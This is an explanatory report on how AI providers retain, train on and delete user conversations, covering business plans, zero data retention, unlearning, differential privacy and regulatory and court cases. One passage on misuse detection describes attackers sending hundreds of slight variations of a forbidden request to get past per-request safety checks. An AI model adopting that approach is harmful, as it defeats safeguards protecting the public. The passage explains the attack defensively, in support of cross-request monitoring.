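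As on personal plans, a rating can override the default without an administrator's agreement. If the buyer uses her company's Claude account and gives the analysis a thumbs-up, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If Claude read the contract through a connection to Google Drive, the stored copy leaves out the raw file but includes any passages she copied into the chat. Ratings are on unless the owner of the Team or Enterprise plan switches them off. In OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out the API, the rating button appears only if the owner has enabled it.

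Safety checks and court orders affect storage more than training. In the *New York Times* lawsuit, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats. Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as ordinary API use, but not Enterprise, Edu or customers with zero data retention. A small company on the Team plan, now called Business, therefore had no more protection from the order than a free user.

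OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

### Zero data retention

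Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after it has answered a request, so it has no stored text that a court could order it to preserve. ZDR goes further than a promise not to train, which OpenAI and Anthropic make to business customers by default.

OpenAI offers ZDR to approved API customers. Its weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs but still lets features store conversations. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, organisations must request ZDR from Anthropic's sales team. ZDR doesn't cover any personal plan or the ordinary chat windows in Claude Team and Enterprise, so the furniture company couldn't get it just by buying Claude Enterprise for its staff. It would need software that uses the API, or the separate version of ZDR for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on Enterprise plans.

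Some storage continues even under ZDR:

- Features that need storage still store data. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, and its API doesn't stop ZDR customers from using this feature.
- Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations, as it does on personal plans. It also retains the results of its safety classifiers, according to Anthropic's page on healthcare data.
- OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its chips for up to 24 hours, so that the model needn't process the same text again.
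- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

### Detecting misuse without keeping the text

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data storage for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up to use these models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one succeeds. If each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 92% (1 − 0.995^500). A system that checks each request and immediately discards it can't recognise the series.

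By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

OpenAI responded to the same problem on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which committed it to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. It also previewed a system, Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations on its own computers, and OpenAI's automated system compares related requests to look for signs of misuse. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to restrict the account, and the customer can reveal some of the text in an appeal.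 OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

The system still has to process the text to check it, so customers depend on OpenAI's software to send back only the alert. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models, after written notice. It may then store their text in encrypted logs that nobody reviews unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A company that has promised its own clients zero retention would need to plan for such a notice.

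In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as moving apart on data retention. Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and have their own staff review the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for the storage. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the system was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers could use zero data retention with the Fable models in the meantime.

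Neither system covers personal plans. Axios notes that people on ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro keep their existing settings.

### Personal accounts at work

A company's contract protects only what employees type into the company's account. In February 2026, US senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the US government's networks. He cited a Politico report that the director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT (Grassley, 2026). If the director used a personal account with the default settings, OpenAI could have trained on the documents.

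Much of the evidence on how often people use personal AI accounts for work comes from companies that sell protection against it. Netskope, a security company, found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks*. TechCentral.ie reports that this was down from 78% a year earlier. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* that another vendor, Harmonic Security, analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI use and found that employees used personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time. Netskope measured the share of people and Harmonic measured the share of time, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

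An MIT study described by Fortune (2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools. These percentages are rough because the study was based partly on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Habit seems to be one reason employees use personal tools. In a British survey published by Microsoft, which sells workplace AI, 41% of employees who used unapproved tools said they were used to them at home, and 28% said their company provided no approved option.

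### Apps and connected services

Many apps send their users' text to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through an API. Those users depend on both the model provider's terms and the app developer's, because the provider's promise not to train on the text doesn't stop the developer from storing or publishing it. WildChat, for example, published conversations collected through such an app, with the users' agreement.

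The developer's agreement with the model provider matters too. Google requires developers to use its paid tier for apps offered to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but its terms contain no such rule for other countries. Someone in the United States could pay for a contract-checking app that runs on Google's unpaid tier, and Google's reviewers could read the contract. The user would have to ask the developer which tier the app uses.

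Connected services create more copies. If the buyer's chatbot sends part of the contract to an outside translation tool, how long the text stays there depends on that tool's policy. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude such services from their zero data retention (ZDR) promises.

### Coding assistants

A coding tool often looks the same whichever contract covers it. Claude Code falls under Anthropic's consumer terms when a programmer signs in with a Pro account, and under its commercial terms when the programmer uses a company's API key.

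GitHub similarly began training by default on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans on 24 April 2026, but not on data from its Business and Enterprise plans. The data includes the code around the cursor, file names and the suggestions users accept. Users who had already opted out stayed opted out. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside AI companies.

GitHub doesn't train on private code that is merely stored on its site. But when a programmer on a personal plan uses Copilot with a private project, the code Copilot processes may go into training unless the programmer has opted out. According to Roboin Blog (2026), projects owned by paid organisations are exempt, and so are members of those organisations, even on personal plans. Employers may not want to rely on these exceptions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bans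 personal Copilot plans for the university's code unless the programmer has switched training off and has written approval.

### Why organisations get better terms

The companies say they want real conversations because these improve their models. GitHub reports that after it trained on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. Such improvements would give a company reason to want everyone's data, so they don't explain why it excludes business customers' data by default.

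Business customers have legal duties and bargaining power. OpenAI cites the financial records, health data and confidential plans that its customers must protect. Anthropic expected its 30-day storage rule to be unpopular and wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", as quoted by Axios. It then designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. By contrast, when Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it notified existing users through a pop-up window and gave them a deadline to respond.

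One objection is that this turns privacy into a product for organisations. A self-employed lawyer on Claude Pro may handle contracts as sensitive as a bank's, yet has to find and check a setting that the bank doesn't need. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) called it unsurprising that GitHub had exempted its business customers from this training.

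Individuals can opt out without paying, but they have to know about the setting. Business accounts are opted out by default, which also protects employees who have never heard of it. Google already gives unpaid API users in Europe the same data terms as paying customers, so a company can offer this protection without charging for it.

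## Can data be taken back after training, and who enforces the promises?

When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase its stored copy and leave the chat out of later training. A model that has already trained on the chat doesn't change, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one chat's effect from it without a lot of computation. Users therefore depend on companies to keep their promises before training starts, and regulators and courts have examined only a few of those promises.

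### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the model

Each adjustment to a model's weights during training builds on the earlier ones, so a record also affects how the model learns from all later data.

Subtracting a record's update from a trained model may not remove all of the record's influence, because the update can also affect later ones. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each record moves the weight halfway towards its own value. Record A has the value 10 and moves the weight from 0 to 5. Record B has the value 20 and moves it from 5 to 12.5. If the developer then subtracts the 5 that A added, the weight is 7.5. A model trained only on B would have ended at 10, because B would have moved the weight by 10 instead of 7.5.

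A chatbot has billions of weights, and each adjustment to them during training combines the effects of many texts. So the tenant's letter about her son's asthma isn't stored in a separate place in the model where an engineer could find and erase it.

### Leaving the record out and training again

The simplest remedy is to drop the letter from the next training run. This costs the company almost nothing, but the current model stays in use until the company retires it. If the company has released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It also has to find the letter, which may be impossible once it has separated the text from her account. Some of the letter's influence could survive even in the next model, because developers train new models partly on text written by older ones.

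Retraining from scratch without the letter removes its effect completely, but no company would repeat months of computing for one person. A company that had used the letter only in post-training could go back to the base model and repeat just that stage, which takes much less computing.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. Removing one record then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. But if 100 removal requests arrive at once and are spread at random, each part has only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of being unaffected, so nearly all 20 models would need retraining. The method also suits language models poorly, because each model would learn from far less text.

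### Machine unlearning

Most research on unlearning tries to change the finished model instead. A common method trains it further to reduce

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how hard the training pushes against the unwanted text. The model learns to give that text a low probability while continuing to predict other text well. If λ is too high, it may start writing nonsense.

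The proper test of whether a model has forgotten unwanted text is to compare it with a model that never trained on that text. Maini and colleagues (2024) made this comparison practical in *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, taught a model facts about them and then tried to make it forget some of them. None of the methods they tested produced a model that behaved like one that had never learned about those authors.

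Models can also regain knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts. The models then recovered other facts that weren't in the retraining data, reaching 88% of their original accuracy on them. They couldn't have worked these facts out from the retraining data, so the information must still have been in the weights.

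Even compressing a model can bring back knowledge it was meant to forget. Developers often round a model's weights to a few possible values so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits, which allows 16 values, they had 83% of it. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel a small change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the nearest permitted value is 0.5, the weight rounds to 0.5 with or without unlearning.

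These studies mostly concern facts that a model could state before unlearning. A model trained only once on the tenant's letter probably couldn't reproduce it even then, so there is less to remove, but there is also no easy way to show her that the removal worked. The company would have to look for a small difference in probabilities, ideally by comparing the model with one retrained without her letter, but unlearning is supposed to make that retraining unnecessary.

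### Blocking the output

A company can instead check each reply and stop any that contain the protected text. This takes effect immediately and needs no retraining, but the information stays in the weights. A filter for exact wording can miss a paraphrase or translation, and it doesn't protect anyone if the weights become public.

Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, and the company has to keep the name on a list to suppress it.

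### A guarantee made before training

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, let M be the training method, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The method is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such pair, whichever of the two contains the extra record. In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy.

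Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tenant's letter was in the training data. The last column, which ignores δ, shows how sure they could become by studying the model.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The usual training method limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise, so that no single record stands out. The noise also makes the model less capable. Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, has an ε of 2 and performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

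The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In VaultGemma's training, a record is a passage of 1,024 tokens, and ε grows in proportion to the number of passages from the same person. Ten passages would have an ε of 20, which lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of up to 485 million. To protect a regular user, a company would have to treat their whole chat history as one record, which requires much more noise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to promise differential privacy for the chats they train on, and they can't add it to a model they have already trained.

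### What the FTC can order

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), the FTC warned businesses against quietly changing their terms of service. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the agency objected to companies that start using customers' data for AI training and disclose it only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The FTC had brought such a case two decades earlier, when it accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, of changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data.

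The FTC's warning leaves companies plenty of room to change their terms openly. Anthropic, for example, announced its new consumer terms in a pop-up in 2025. The FTC would have a much clearer case against a company that trained on chats after promising not to, but it would need evidence from inside the company.

The agency has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them. The company also used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order over data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

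Such an order avoids the problem of unlearning, because the company must delete the whole model. It also removes the benefit of breaking the rules. But deleting a chatbot that a billion people use would affect far more people than deleting a photo app's face recognition. The FTC isn't known to have ordered any leading chatbot developer to do this.

The closest case to a chatbot user's deletion request involved Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon had repeatedly assured users that they could delete their voice recordings. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and ignoring parents' deletion requests, in breach of COPPA, a children's privacy law. The Justice Department filed the case on the agency's behalf.

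Amazon settled for $25 million. According to the FTC, it also had to delete inactive child accounts. Once a customer had asked it to delete voice recordings, location data or children's information, Amazon could no longer use them to create or improve any data product. This keeps the data out of later training, but the remedy is weaker than Everalbum's, which also covered existing models. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but COPPA allows penalties for a first violation. The result might therefore have been different if a chatbot company had ignored an adult's deletion request.

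### Legitimate interest and the right to object

European law puts the first burden on the company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis for doing so. Consent is one, but AI companies usually rely on another, called legitimate interest. It has three conditions:

- The company must have a lawful and genuine interest, such as improving its chatbot.
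- It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
- People's rights and interests must not outweigh the company's interest.

The third condition depends partly on what people would expect. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in a fast-track case to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, partly because users could object. A private conversation about a child's illness is a harder case, since people expect fewer strangers to read it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that AI development can rely on legitimate interest. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, was still undecided in June 2026.

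Someone whose data a company uses on this basis can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. This right covers more people than a switch in a user's account does. If the tenant lived in France and named her landlord in the letter, he could object even though he has never used the chatbot. In practice, he wouldn't know about the letter. The company may also have removed the details it would need to identify him in the data, and the GDPR doesn't require it to collect new ones just to answer his request.

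### Does a model contain personal data?

People's right to demand changes to a trained model depends on whether the model holds personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any, so people's rights apply to the training data and the chatbot's outputs but not to the weights. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a position less favourable to developers in its Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested.

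The EDPB advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract people's data from it and that ordinary use could reveal the data, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. By that standard, a model that can reproduce a private person's address is not anonymous, while one that was trained on the address once and almost never produces it might be. The company must document why it thinks its model qualifies, and it could offer differential privacy as evidence.

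Regulators can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete some or all of the training data or the model itself. But if the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, even if the training broke the law, so a company could face a penalty for collecting the data and still keep the model. The EDPB also lists ways for a company to strengthen its case, such as letting people opt out without giving reasons and giving them time to object between collecting their data and training on it.

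Similarly, California's privacy law has stated since January 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI after press reports about the March 2023 bug that exposed the titles of users' chats, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. Its main finding was that OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the bug, told users too little about how it used their data and had no system for checking their ages. It ordered the company to run a six-month information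 campaign in the Italian media.

On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). When a company has its main European office in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Ireland's regulator recognised the company's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings a few weeks earlier, and it decided on the fine nine months later.

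The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that February, and it had sent Ireland the files on continuing ones. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because a case belongs to whichever regulator is in charge when the final decision is made. It reasoned that using a fixed date is clearer than debating whether each violation had ended. The court didn't rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the legal basis for training.

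Legal scholars criticise this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?*, a European Law Blog article, and warn of an enforcement gap in which a company could launch a product before it has a European office, open one during an investigation, and have the case moved to the country it chose. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, which remain undecided. No appeal seems to have been reported.

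The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up European enforcement in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out the €5 million fine that Italy's Garante imposed in 2025 on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. No European court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on its users' chats.

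### When a court overrides deletion

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers sought ChatGPT's conversation logs to measure how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit.

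Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats, and that OpenAI could use them only to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that chats already saved under the order remained available for the case, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the *Times* had flagged.

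By then the two sides were fighting over which chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out chats from business plans and the API. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it also excluded deleted and temporary chats. The sample therefore didn't include the chats that the court had stopped OpenAI from deleting in 2025, because they were outside the date range and deleted and temporary chats were excluded.

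OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer and dismissed the argument that handing over the full sample would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it has complied, under controls that restrict copying and printing. De-identification is never perfect, so some of the chats may still identify people.

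Anthropic is in this position too. OpenAI complains that the judge and the *Times* both pointed to Anthropic's willingness to produce 5 million user conversations in another case.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them. The site ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published an extract from the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They could therefore show what the model produced without the filter.

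The publishers asked the court on 9 July to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that some of the deletion continued after a court order to preserve them. They also say OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million chats that the sample was "unusable". They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December.

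The motion shows how a company's duties can conflict. OpenAI may have deleted some chats because it had promised to erase those that users deleted. Heavier redaction protects users but makes the logs less useful as evidence.

The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use under US copyright law, was still undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The answer could affect the models, because the *Times* asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, suggested a narrower outcome, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. OpenAI could change how it fetches and reproduces pages without retraining its models.

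### Which promises have been tested

| Promise or duty | Who has examined it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon deletes Alexa recordings on request | FTC and Justice Department | $25 million settlement and limits on later use |
| OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request | US court in New York | The court suspended deletion for many accounts in 2025; the publishers' complaints about other deletions are undecided |
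| OpenAI has a legal basis for training on personal data | Italy's Garante and a Rome court | The Garante found a violation; the court annulled the decision without ruling on this point |
| Chatbot companies keep opted-out chats out of training | No regulator or court, as far as is publicly known | Rests on the companies' word |
| They remove personal details before training | The same; the New York orders concern copies made for the lawsuit | Rests on the companies' word |
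| They don't train on business customers' data by default | The same | Rests on the companies' word, though customers could sue for breach of contract |

A regulator can demand the internal records needed to check the untested promises. Ireland's regulator has that power over OpenAI. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations.
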